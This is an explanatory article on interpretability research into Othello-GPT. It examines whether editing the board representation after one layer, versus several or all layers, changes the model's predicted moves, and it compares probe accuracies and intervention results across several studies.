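# Does editing one layer of a language model show that it uses an internal board?

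## What is a board representation, and how is one edited?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence. The items are usually pieces of words, but they can also be moves in a board game. The model's whole input is then a list of moves such as C5, C4, E3, and it receives neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Researchers have nevertheless been able to work out which tiles are empty, and which player's piece is on each of the others, from the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way from the list of moves to a prediction. A pattern in the activations that encodes what is on each tile is a *board representation*.

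Finding such a pattern doesn't show whether the model uses it. The usual test is to alter the pattern while the model is running so that it fits a slightly different board, then check whether the predicted moves change to match. Much of the evidence comes from one small model, Othello-GPT. A transformer, the standard design for language models, processes its input in a series of layers, and results differ on how many layers need to be altered. Some researchers alter the activations after one layer, others after five or all eight.

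### The game and the model

Black and White play Othello on a board of 8 by 8 tiles, with letters for the columns and numbers for the rows. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc traps an unbroken row, column or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move loses the turn.

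Suppose Black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5 between black discs on C5 and E5, so D5 turns black. White has one disc left, on E4, and three legal replies: C4, which traps D4; C6, which traps D5 on the diagonal; and E6, which traps E5. F4 is empty, but White can't play there because no line from F4 runs across black discs to a white one.

Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves immediately shows which tiles are occupied. Their colours are harder to work out, because one move can flip discs several tiles away and the same disc can change colour many times in a game.

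Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. The model has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, uses vectors of 512 numbers, and has about 25 million adjustable parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc (the four centre tiles start out full). It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned which moves are legal rather than which are good.

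On games outside the training set, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. Memorizing whole games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. A version they trained on championship games had an error rate of 5.17%, but the figures below are for the model trained on random play.

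The 0.01% covers only the model's most probable move at each point. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) had the model play 1,000 games by drawing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities, and 885 games stayed legal to the end. This test is stricter because a single illegal move among the 58 makes the whole game count as a failure. The model is also slightly less accurate after a skipped turn, which the move list does not mark. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that its top prediction was legal 99.94% of the time overall and 98.67% of the time after a skip.

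### The grid of activations

Each move in the input occupies one *position*, its place in the sequence. The model begins by turning the move at each position into a vector of 512 numbers. Every layer then makes two additions to that vector. First the attention heads bring in information from other positions. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position separately and adds its own output:

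*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

The running total is called the *residual stream*. A layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote only by adding the opposite. After layer 8, a last linear step converts the vector at the final position into one score per possible move, and the scores become probabilities.

It helps to picture the activations as a grid, with a column for each position and a row for each layer. For a game of 20 moves the grid has 8 × 20 = 160 cells, each of which holds a vector of 512 numbers. Information flows upward and to the right but never to the left, because attention in this kind of model is *causal*: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions only. The cell for move 12 at layer 5 takes its input from the layer-4 cells for moves 1 to 12. Move 13 has no influence on it. (Without this restriction the model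 could copy the answer during training.)

The columns therefore correspond to different stages of the game. Activations at the twelfth position can represent the board after twelve moves, and those at the twentieth can represent it after twenty. The grid contains both. Changing the vector at the last position after layer 4 changes what layers 5 to 8 compute at that position but leaves the 19 columns to its left unchanged.

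### Reading the board with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations after the model has been trained. For Othello-GPT, the probe takes the vector from one cell of the grid and gives three probabilities for each tile, one for each state the tile can be in. Researchers get the correct answers by replaying the game.

A *linear* probe multiplies the 512 numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for "empty", "black" and "white". It predicts whichever label has the largest sum. Each set of weights is in effect a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far the vector points that way. A *nonlinear* probe has a hidden layer in between, which allows it to combine several features before making a prediction. Its results are more open to doubt, because a strong enough probe could compute the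 board from simpler information about the moves.

Li and colleagues got poor results from linear probes, but their nonlinear probes classified up to 98.3% of tiles correctly. As a control, they applied nonlinear probes to a network with random weights. These probes got about a quarter of the tiles wrong at every layer, so the probe alone could not explain all of the accuracy on the trained model. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stores the board in a nonlinear form.

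The problem was how the tiles were labelled. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out that the model predicts moves for both players, so it is more natural to label each tile relative to the player whose turn it is, as mine, yours or empty. In this *mine/yours coding*, a black disc on F5 that is not flipped is "mine" when Black is to move, "yours" one move later, then "mine" again. A linear probe for "black" needs one direction that means the same thing at every move, but the sign of the mine/yours direction for a black disc flips each time. The nonlinear probe can solve this by combining "whose turn is it?" with "mine or yours?", which Nanda suspects it had learned to do.

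Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes with the new labels and got above 99% in the later layers. Setting their accuracies beside the older ones takes some care, because papers on Othello-GPT do not number layers alike. Li and colleagues count from 1 to 8. Nanda and colleagues have columns from 0 to 7, and in their black/white results column 0 is the vector before any layer has run, with an accuracy of about 62%. In their mine/yours results column 0 already stands at 90.9%. A vector that encodes nothing but the latest move could hardly support that, so the mine/yours row very probably starts after the first layer. With that alignment, the percentages of tiles that the probes read correctly are:

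| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Nonlinear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Linear, mine/yours (Nanda and colleagues) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

A later measurement supports the alignment. Cao and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 7, so their "layer 5" is the network's sixth layer. They always read the vector after the layer has run, and report accuracies of 99.4%, 99.5% and 99.4% for layers 5 to 7. Misnumbering a layer by one is harmless in a table of accuracies, but it matters more when identifying which single layer was edited.

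The linear black/white scores are weaker evidence than they seem. (They also vary between studies; Nanda and colleagues report about 75%.) Garg found that one can guess about 80% of the board without computing any captures, from simple facts such as whether anyone has played on the tile, who did, and how long ago. A linear black/white probe on the same games reached 74.5%, which is no evidence that the model keeps track of flipped discs. The linear mine/yours probe reached 98.6%, compared with 81% for guessing without captures, and that gap needs explaining.

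So the board is readable in a simple form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. As Nanda notes, the probe could be picking up a leftover or a side effect of some other computation. The model might choose its moves by rules of thumb about the move list, while the pattern the probe detects has no effect on them. Probe accuracy would be the same either way, so higher accuracy can't establish whether the model uses the board.

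### The editing test

To test whether the model uses its internal record of the board, Li and colleagues gave it a partial game, read the board state with a probe, and noted the moves it predicted. They then chose one tile to change, for instance from white to black. Partway through the model's computation, they altered the vector at the last position until the probe's output matched the new board, then let the model finish its prediction. If the model uses this record, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board.

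Li and colleagues altered the vector with gradient descent, one of two common methods. Gradient descent usually trains a network by adjusting its weights, but they left the weights alone and adjusted the activations. They computed a small change to the 512 numbers that would bring the probe's output closer to the edited board, made that change, and repeated the process. Because the same 512 numbers encode all 64 tiles, an edit meant for one tile might disturb others. They tried a penalty for such side effects and found that it did not clearly help.

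The second way is simpler, and the linear probes made it possible. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's own direction to the vector:

*edited vector = original vector + α × direction for "this tile is mine"*

Here α sets the strength of the push. The directions for "yours" and "empty" work the same way, so an edit can also erase a disc.

Either method changes one cell of the grid, but the experimenter must also choose which layers to apply it after. A *single-layer edit* changes the vector after one layer, and the later layers run without further edits. A *multi-layer edit* repeats the change after several layers, and an *all-layer edit* repeats it after every layer. If the edits run from some layer through the last, the first layer edited is the *start layer*, written L_s.

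In the opening from earlier, Black has played C5 and White can legally reply at C4, C6 or E6. Suppose E5 is edited from black to white, which in mine/yours coding means from "yours" to "mine". White now has discs on E4 and E5. E6 is no longer legal, because the disc it would have trapped, E5, is now white. C4 and C6 remain legal, and two more moves become legal. B5 traps C5 and D5 against the new white disc, and C3 traps D4 against it on the diagonal.

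Scoring uses the model's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, here four. The *error count* is the number of illegal moves among those predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. If the top four are B5, C3, C4 and C6, the count is 0. If they are C3, C4, C6 and E6, the count is 2, because E6 is illegal and B5 is missing.

A case with any errors has at least two. The lists of predicted and legal moves both have N entries, so if they share k moves, N − k predictions are wrong and N − k legal moves are missing, for a total of 2(N − k) errors. Li and colleagues report an average of 0.12 for edits over five layers, which amounts to 120 errors in 1,000 cases. At most 60 cases, or 6%, therefore contained any error, and the share is smaller if some had more than two. The method is lenient in one respect, because it takes N from the rules of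 the game. The model gets credit for ranking the legal moves first even if its probabilities don't separate them cleanly from the rest.

The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 cases. Legal play can reach the boards in the first set but not those in the second. The example above would belong in the second set, because a board with five discs can only come after Black's first move, which always leaves four black discs and one white, not three and two. Li and colleagues meant the unreachable boards as the stricter test. No game in the training data can have led to them, so the model can't succeed by recalling what usually follows.

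Changing one tile often leaves most of the legal moves the same, so an error count has to be compared with a baseline. The *null baseline* is the number of errors when the model is not edited but its predictions are still scored against the edited board. It averages 2.68 on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. Nanda and colleagues report 2.72 for flipped discs and 2.73 for erased ones. An edit with no effect would score about 2.7, and one that only scrambles the model could score worse.

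Li and colleagues do not state exactly how they counted the baseline. In the example, the unedited model should rank C4, C6 and E6 highest. If they took its top four moves, the count is 4, unless the fourth move is B5 or C3. If they compared only the two lists of legal moves, the count is 3. This second method is unlikely, because they report that the two lists differ by 2.12 tiles on average, well below the baseline of 2.68.

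The rule has also changed since then. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) counts a move as predicted when the model gives it a probability above 0.01, however many moves that makes. This is stricter, because the number of legal moves no longer determines how many predictions are counted. Under this rule, the number of wrong predictions need not equal the number of missed moves, so a failed case can have just one error. An average of 0.12 errors per case would then allow failures in up to 12% of cases.

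## Why did the best-known experiments edit several layers?

In the two best-known editing experiments on Othello-GPT, the researchers needed an edit that worked but weren't looking for the smallest one. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the board in the activations affects the predicted moves at all. They repeated their edit after five of the eight layers because they expected a single edit to fail. Nanda and colleagues wanted to confirm that the mine/yours directions are the ones the model uses. They repeated their edit after all eight layers, and they report that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers.

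In both experiments, other things changed along with the number of layers, so the results don't measure how many layers an edit needs.

### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues changed the vector with the help of their nonlinear probe. Suppose F6 holds a white disc and the edit should turn it black. The probe for the current layer might give the tile a probability of 0.98 of being white, 0.01 of being black and 0.01 of being empty. The *loss* is a number for how badly this fits the target, namely the negative logarithm of the probability of "black". It starts at −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and would fall to about 0.1 if the probability of "black" rose to 0.9. One step of the edit is

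*new vector = old vector − α × gradient of the loss*

The gradient has 512 numbers, one for each number in the vector. Each is the rate at which the loss rises as the corresponding number in the vector increases. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and α sets the size of the step. Because the probe has a hidden layer, the best direction depends on the vector's current values, so the procedure computes a new gradient at every step.

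Li and colleagues repeated this edit from the start layer L_s through layer 8. With L_s = 4 and a game of 20 moves, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the network normally through layer 4.
2. Edit the vector at position 20 until the layer-4 probe reads F6 as black.
3. Run layer 5 on the edited vector and the 19 unedited vectors to its left.
4. Edit the new vector at position 20 with the layer-5 probe.
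5. Continue in the same way through layer 8, then convert the last edited vector into move scores.

That makes five edits, after layers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

After the first edit, the vector at position 20 fits the new board, but the vectors at the 19 earlier positions still fit the old game. The attention heads in layer 5 bring information from those positions into position 20. Li and colleagues therefore thought that changing one layer was "unlikely to be effective", so they repeated the edit at several layers. In an example from their appendix, the edited tile went back to its old colour in the next layer and stayed edited only after they repeated the edit.

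The argument is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Every edit changed only the last position, so five edits left the 19 earlier columns unedited, just as one would have. Repeating the edit overwrites whatever each layer has brought back from those columns, but the old information remains in them. A direct test would edit the earlier positions as well, or block the attention heads from reading them, and then check whether a single edit lasts.

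The procedure controlled the model very well. With L_s = 4, the average error count was 0.12 on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, about 96% and 98% below their null baselines. The results were therefore no worse on the unreachable boards, which were the stricter test.

Both figures come from the best start layer in the sweep, which Li and colleagues picked using the same cases they report. This inflates the result, though probably not by much, because the same start layer was best on both sets.

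### Layer 4 or layer 5?

In an appendix, Li and colleagues name 5 as the best start layer instead of 4. The most likely explanation is that the number comes from another version of the paper, which counts a move as predicted when its probability exceeds 1/(2N), where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. With four legal moves, the threshold is 0.125. Under this rule, a start layer of 5 gave the lowest errors, 0.22 on reachable boards and 0.18 on unreachable ones, against null baselines of 2.23 and 1.76. The appendix that names 5 also gives an error of 0.22 for reachable boards, which is consistent with this explanation.

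The best start is layer 4 under one scoring rule, which means five edits, and layer 5 under another, which means four. But the error count also varies for reasons unrelated to layers. With the start fixed at layer 5, Li and colleagues tried ten weights for the penalty on side effects, from 0 to 0.9, and the error ranged between 0.19 and 0.77 with no clear trend. Given that much variation, a small gap between two neighbouring start layers is little reason to choose one over the other.

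In the same version of the paper, Li and colleagues also tried edits based on linear black/white probes, and all of them did worse than leaving the model alone. The mine/yours coding explains why. Repeating an edit in the wrong direction made the predictions worse, which is evidence against the idea that multi-layer edits work only because any large enough disturbance, repeated often enough, could produce the right moves.

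### The start layer also sets the number of edits

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results from early starts to changing shallow layers, where the model has not yet built a reliable board. They say late starts do poorly because, although they change the board that the probe reads, they leave too little computation for the model to work out new moves from it.

A measurement by Nanda and colleagues supports the second explanation. They took the vector after each layer and applied the network's last linear step to it straight away, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The top move was illegal 21.5% of the time after layer 1 and 7.9% after layer 4. After layers 5, 6 and 7, the rate was 4.9%, 1.5% and 0.4%. By layer 6 the model has usually settled on a legal move, so an edit after layer 7 comes when most of the work is over. (Finding one legal move is easier than ranking all of them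 first, as the editing benchmark requires, so the full set may take longer.)

Still, the sweep can't confirm this explanation, because moving the start layer changes more than the time left for computation. The procedure always continues to layer 8, so a later start also means fewer edits:

| Start layer L_s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
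| Layers that run after the first edit | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The start layer and the number of edits always add up to 9, so starting later means making fewer edits. If errors rise once the start layer reaches 5 or 6, the model may have too few layers left to use the new board, as Li and colleagues think. But three edits may also be too few to hold the new board in place, or may add too little in total. All three explanations predict that errors rise with a later start.

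Early starts are more informative. Starting at layer 1 gives the model more edits and more time than starting at layer 4, yet it did worse, so the problem can't be too few edits. One possible reason is that the early boards are unreliable.

By design, the sweep can include only one single-layer edit, at L_s = 8. No layer runs after that edit, only the last linear step, which converts the vector directly into move scores. The model therefore cannot apply the rules of Othello to the altered board. The edit can succeed only if the change that produces the intended probe output also happens to raise the scores of the new legal moves and lower the scores of moves that are no longer legal. A failure at layer 8 is therefore not evidence about whether a single edit after layer 4 would work.

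The poor results from late starts also suggest that the layers between the early and late edits compute something from the edited vector. If the last one or two edits in the five-edit procedure produced the whole effect by changing the move scores directly, starting at layer 7 or 8 should work about as well as starting at layer 4, but it works worse.

Separating the effect of the number of edits from that of the start layer would take a different experiment. One could start at layer 4 every time and edit between one and five consecutive layers, so that the same number of layers followed the first edit in every run. Alternatively, one could make a single edit and move it from layer 1 to layer 7. Li and colleagues' procedure allows neither, since it can't stop editing before layer 8.

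### Adding a vector after every layer

Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network, setup and scoring, with 1,000 test cases. They added one vector after each of the eight layers, in the direction given by that layer's own probe, instead of taking gradient steps. These directions are similar from one layer to the next.

Their results, with the gradient method for comparison where they report it, were as follows (average errors per case):

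| Edit | Null baseline | Gradient edit with nonlinear probe | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Same experiment in end games | 1.988 | not reported | 0.112 |
| Cancel a capture by subtracting "flipped" | 1.686 | not reported | 0.486 |

The two methods give nearly the same results for flipping a disc (0.10 and 0.12), so the linear directions give about as much control as the nonlinear probe, which is what Nanda and colleagues wanted to show.

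Erasing a disc worked even better, with 20 errors in 1,000 cases. This test is harder than it may seem, because playing on the emptied tile may be legal again, and a perfect score then requires the model to rank that tile among its top moves. But that move is already in the input, and no training game contains the same move twice, so a model that followed the rule "never repeat a move" would get such cases wrong.

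The model may rely less on the board in end games. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes read all 64 tiles correctly with the first layer at which the top N moves were all legal. From about move 30 onwards, the moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the whole board correctly. This held even when they required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that make the legal moves legal. A shortcut might well be enough when few empty tiles are left, since most of them may be playable. Yet editing the board in end games still reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

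Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have several mechanisms, or that it may make a rough guess early on and correct it with the board in later layers. If the second explanation is right, an edit would have to be present in the later layers to affect the answer. An edit to every layer includes those layers, so its success doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

The last row of the table is about which discs the latest move flipped, which a linear probe can also read. Nanda and colleagues picked one of these discs at random and subtracted its "flipped" direction to make the model treat the disc as not captured. About 29% of the baseline errors remained, compared with about 4% when they flipped a disc with the mine/yours directions. A direction that a probe reads well can therefore have a fairly weak effect on the model's predictions.

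The success of the all-layer edit is also a problem for Li and colleagues' explanation of why edits that start in early layers do worse. If changing the shallow layers were harmful in itself, an edit after every layer should do worse too. Instead, it did slightly better than their best five-layer edit on the same network, so the harm must depend on how one edits those layers. Gradient descent on an early nonlinear probe may find a change that produces the desired probe output but has little meaning in the model's own computation, while the linear direction, which stays similar across layers, keeps its meaning in later ones. Neither paper tests this.

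### How many layers were enough?

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues compare edits to different sets of layers. They conclude that "a sufficient number of layers need to be intervened" before the model changes its predictions. Unlike Li and colleagues' sweep, this comparison comes from a method that can stop at any layer, so it bears more directly on the number of edits. (Their sentence has an "either" in front of the quoted words and no "or" after them, so they may have meant to add a second condition.)

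The researchers suggest two possible reasons but test neither. Information that earlier layers wrote may still be in the residual stream, where later layers can use it, or the model may compensate for the edit (self-repair).

An edit to fewer layers might also fail just because it is weaker. If Nanda and colleagues used the same strength α for every set of layers, an edit to two layers adds the vector twice, and an edit to eight layers adds it eight times. They give no value for α, so the paper doesn't rule this out.

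### The total size of the edit

The residual stream is a running total, so repeated additions accumulate. Adding the same vector after each of the eight layers leaves eight times as much of it in the final vector as adding it once, if no layer changes its output in response. In practice, the layers may cancel some of the addition or add to it.

In a made-up example, each tile has a score that is positive when the vector represents the tile as "mine" and negative when it represents it as "yours". One tile's score is −4 after every layer of the unedited run. The aim is to make that score positive, and one ordinary edit adds 3.

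Suppose first that later layers don't change what an edit adds. A single edit after layer 4 raises the score from −4 to −1, where it stays, so the tile still counts as "yours". Editing after every layer gives −1, 2, 5 and so on, up to 20 after layer 8. The single edit failed because it was too small. Adding 24 after layer 4 would also bring the final score to 20. An experimenter who compared only the small single edit with the repeated edits would wrongly conclude that editing one layer isn't enough.

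Now suppose that each layer undoes half of any departure from −4. A single edit of 3 after layer 4 fades, and the score is back at about −3.8 by the end. If the edit is repeated after every later layer, the score settles near 2. This time a single edit of 24 also fades, and the score falls from 20 after layer 4 to 8, 2, −1 and finally −2.5.

These are the scores after layer 8 in both situations, along with one more edit that spreads a total of 3 over all eight layers:

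| Edit | Total added | If the layers leave it alone | If each layer undoes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 3 after layer 4 | 3 | −1 | −3.8 |
| 0.375 after every layer | 3 | −1 | −3.3 |
| 3 after every layer | 24 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 24 after layer 4 | 24 | 20 | −2.5 |

In both situations, adding 3 once fails and adding 3 eight times succeeds, so comparing those two edits doesn't show whether the model undoes edits or the single edit was too weak. The edit in the last row does, because it adds the same total as the all-layer edit but at one layer. To find out whether the number of layers matters, an experimenter has to vary that number while keeping the total fixed, and then vary the total while keeping the layers fixed.

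In the last row, when each layer undoes half, the final score is negative, but layers 5, 6 and 7 all receive a positive score. If those layers work out the legal moves, the single large edit could still change the prediction. It would therefore help to record the tile's score after every layer, as well as the predicted moves.

Increasing α won't necessarily make a single edit work. Layers in GPT-style models rescale the vector before they process it, so making one direction very large shrinks everything else, including the information about the other 63 tiles. An edit may therefore fail because it is too weak to flip the tile or because it is so strong that it obscures the rest of the board. A fair test of a single-layer edit has to try a range of strengths, since failure at one value of α is only weak evidence that the edit can't work.

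### Edits that limit their own size

With Li and colleagues' method, the total is harder to work out because the size of each edit depends on the probe's output. The gradient steps get smaller as that output approaches the target. Other things being equal, the gradient is about a hundred times smaller when the probability of "black" is 0.99 than when it is 0.01. The second edit therefore adds almost nothing if the probe still classifies F6 as black after layer 5, but it may be as large as the first if F6 has gone back to white.

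Five gradient edits can therefore amount to anything from a little more than one full edit to five full edits, depending on how much of each edit the layers in between undo. Li and colleagues also found that their results were robust to changes in α and in the number of steps, as one would expect if the probe's reading limits the size of each edit. Measuring how far each edit moved the vector would show how well a single edit after a middle layer would work, which the robustness result does not.

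Nanda's earlier post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, used another kind of edit. According to a comment under the post, the edit multiplied the vector's coordinate along the "mine versus theirs" direction by −X. With X = 1, a coordinate of −4 becomes 4 and a coordinate of −1 becomes 1. The size of the change is then proportional to how strongly the model represents the tile, whereas adding a fixed vector moves both coordinates by the same amount.

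Setting a coordinate also helps when the edit covers several layers. If "original" refers to the unedited run, one can set the coordinate to 4 after layer 4 and again after layer 5 without the edits adding up, because the second edit only restores what layer 5 has removed. (If it refers to the current value, the second edit would flip the tile back.) With a fixed target, an all-layer edit would hold the tile at the same score that a single edit gives it at its own layer. Any remaining difference in the predictions would then be much better evidence that the edit has to be repeated.

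*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* shows that the strength of an edit and the number of layers edited are separate choices in a model trained on chess games too. For Othello, Li and colleagues repeated their edit at several layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) instead makes one edit at a middle layer and lets the remaining layers run.

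## Has an edit at one layer changed Othello-GPT's moves?

An edit after a single middle layer can change Othello-GPT's predicted moves, sometimes almost completely. But the researchers who showed this did not use the error count, so their results can't be compared directly with the 0.12 and 0.10 errors per case for the multi-layer edits.

### Replacing the vector with one made from a board

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffrey Chiu trained an eight-layer model on random legal games and fitted a linear mine/yours probe to each layer. (They number the layers 1 to 8, and their accuracies match the mine/yours row of Nanda and colleagues to within 0.1 points throughout, which supports reading that row as starting after the first layer.)

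The probe turns the 512 numbers of a vector into 192, three for each tile. To make an edit, Hazineh and colleagues had to go the other way, from a board to a vector that the probe would read as that board:

*L(z′) = s′*

Here L is the probe, s′ is the desired board and z′ is the vector to put into the model. Many vectors satisfy the equation, because 192 conditions can't determine 512 numbers. The researchers chose one by training a second linear network as an approximate inverse of the probe. They replaced the model's own vector after one layer with this network's output and let the remaining layers run. They tried each layer in turn. They write that they intervene "at each layer", which could suggest editing all the layers at once, but in the caption to their diagram they specify a single layer.

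This edit replaces the whole vector, so it erases anything the probe doesn't read, such as a partial computation of the next move, unless the inverse map happens to supply something similar.

In their first demonstration, they chose a possible next move in one game, flipped each disc in turn after layer 6, and recorded how the move's score changed. The score rose when a flip would make the move legal and fell when a flip would make it illegal. This is what one would expect if layers 7 and 8 work from the edited board, but the demonstration covers only one game.

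### The two-move test

To compare layers, Hazineh and colleagues took a partial game and two possible next moves, move 1 and move 2. They ran the model on the game followed by move 2, but after one layer they replaced the vector with one for the board that move 1 would have produced. If the later layers use the board, the model's scores should resemble those it gives when it receives move 1.

They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity:

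*cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)*

The lists a and b hold the scores for all possible moves in the two runs. The result is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, and 0 if they are at right angles. Hazineh and colleagues averaged this similarity over 50 games for each layer and game length, then compared the average with the similarity before the edit.

The comparison is needed because different moves can leave the opponent with the same options. Black's four possible openings form two pairs. Both openings in a pair give White the same three legal replies, so the model's outputs for them should match without any edit. The two pairs have no replies in common.

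The two-move test is easier than the one-tile benchmark in one respect. Its two inputs differ only in their last move, and attention is causal, so the activations at every earlier position are identical in the two runs. Li and colleagues expected a single edit to fail because the earlier positions would still fit the old board, but in this test nothing at those positions conflicts with the new board.

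It also follows that a perfect edit would work after any layer. Copying the exact vector from the move-1 run into the move-2 run would make everything after it the same as in the move-1 run, so the similarity would be 1. If an edit gives a lower similarity, it must be because the vector from the inverse map differs from the real one.

### Middle layers and early games

The edits worked best when made after the middle layers and early in the game. Edits made after layers 7 and 8 seemed to have no effect on the next move. Hazineh and colleagues found this surprising because the probe classifies 99.5% of tiles correctly at both layers, its highest accuracy at any layer.

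The late failures show that a vector made from the board alone lacks something the model has added by then. They don't show that the vector has stopped mattering, since the real vector would have worked even there. The missing part is most likely the choice of moves, because the model has usually settled on a legal move by layer 6. A linear map from boards to vectors can't supply that choice, because whether a move is legal depends on a combination of tiles, which a sum of separate contributions from each tile can't capture. An edit after layer 8 leaves no layer to work out the moves, and an edit after layer 7 leaves only one, which apparently isn't enough.

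Hazineh and colleagues give a similar explanation. They think the board is complete by the middle layers and that the model then uses it to choose a move. They also sorted the attention heads by what they attend to. Heads that follow one player's moves make up about 87% of layer 6, but only 22% of layer 7 and 27% of layer 8. This drop comes exactly where the edits stop working, but the match is only suggestive.

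They suggest that the model may fall back on surface statistics late in the game, because few continuations are left. But Nanda and colleagues' all-layer edits still worked well in end games, so the model can't have stopped using the board altogether. Another possible explanation is probe accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate towards the end of a game, and an edit that inverts a less accurate probe should also work less well. The two-move test can't distinguish between these explanations.

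### Smaller models

Hazineh and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with fewer layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. Even the smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes also recovered the board from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the full model, where they get about 91% of tiles right. Yet edits to the one-layer models had no causal effect. A model with four layers and one head per layer gave results similar to the full model's.

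They conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it to choose moves. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. In a one-layer model, the edit comes after the only layer, so no later layer can use the edited board. Edits after the last layer also fail in the eight-layer model, and nobody takes that as evidence that it ignores its board.

The four-layer result is more informative because it suggests that a single edit can work in a model with half the layers and an eighth of the heads per layer, as long as some layers run after the edit.

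### Flipping one coordinate

Nanda changed much less of the vector in his 2023 post. Multiplying a tile's mine/yours coordinate by −X, as he did, amounts to

*new vector = old vector − (1 + X) × (old vector · d) × d*

Here d is a direction of length 1 that points towards "mine" and away from "yours". The edit changes only the vector's coordinate along d. X = 1 flips that coordinate's sign, and X = 0 would erase the tile's colour. Nanda tried values of X up to 16.

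He made the edit after layer 4 "with no further intervention", so it was a single-layer edit. His software counts layers from 0, so this is the network's fifth layer. The first attempt, with X = 1, worked well. When a later case failed, he moved the edit one layer earlier and got good results. He also flipped F5 and F6 together to make G6 illegal, but the effect was weaker and more fragile.

The edits moved the probabilities only part of the way. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves had a log-probability of around −2, or about 13.5%, and illegal moves around −11, or about 0.002%. He describes raising a move from −11 to −4, or about 1.8%, as an example of an incomplete edit that he still considers a major effect. The move is then about 1,100 times as likely as before, but only about a seventh as likely as the moves that were legal all along.

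If the newly legal move has a probability of 1.8% and every illegal move is near 0.002%, the new move ranks among the top N and causes no error on the benchmark. It also passes the 1% cutoff that Lee and colleagues use, but it fails the alternative rule of Li and colleagues, which sets a threshold of about 7% when there are seven legal moves. An edit can therefore leave the new move's probability far too low and still get a perfect error count, so Nanda's edits might have scored better on the benchmark than his description suggests.

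That remains a guess, because he looked at only a few cases and had to adjust X to get good results. He calls the edits "the weakest part of my investigation". His probe was also trained on activations from two layers after the edit, which probably made the edits work less well.

### A nearly complete edit, and its side effects

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin tested the limits of such edits. Baldwin trained a new copy of the model on 5 million games and fitted a separate probe to each layer. After layer 4 (counting from 1), the basic edit adds the direction for a tile's new state, with a strength tuned by hand.

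In one example, Baldwin flipped two discs, one from black to white and the other from white to black. The illegal moves disappeared from the predictions, and the newly legal moves became as probable as the others. Baldwin states that editing a single layer was enough. Editing a single layer was also enough to put a disc on an empty tile. This is a harder change because, in training, a tile outside the centre holds a disc only if the move list contains a move there, and here it doesn't.

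Baldwin's example, which edits a layer next to Nanda's usual choice, suggests that Nanda's probabilities changed only partly because of the details of the edit, rather than because editing one layer can produce only part of the effect. It doesn't show how often a well-tuned edit succeeds.

Baldwin also found edits that went wrong. In one position, flipping the corner disc on A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the model gave a low probability to B4, which was legal. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also turned B2 black, and the model's predictions made sense for that board. The benchmark would count this as an error even though the model was using its board correctly, so a high error count can come from imprecise edits as well as from a board the model doesn't use.

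The overlap may come from the model or from the probe, which may have learned that B2 is a weak clue to A1. Either way, Baldwin considered it infeasible to flip ten or more discs by adding separate directions.

### A board from another game

For larger changes, Baldwin used a method close to that of Hazineh and colleagues. It sets a target value for "empty", "mine" and "theirs" on every tile, multiplies these values by the probe's pseudo-inverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square), and overwrites the whole vector after one layer with the result. Baldwin based the target values on averages and calls this probably the least rigorous part of the method.

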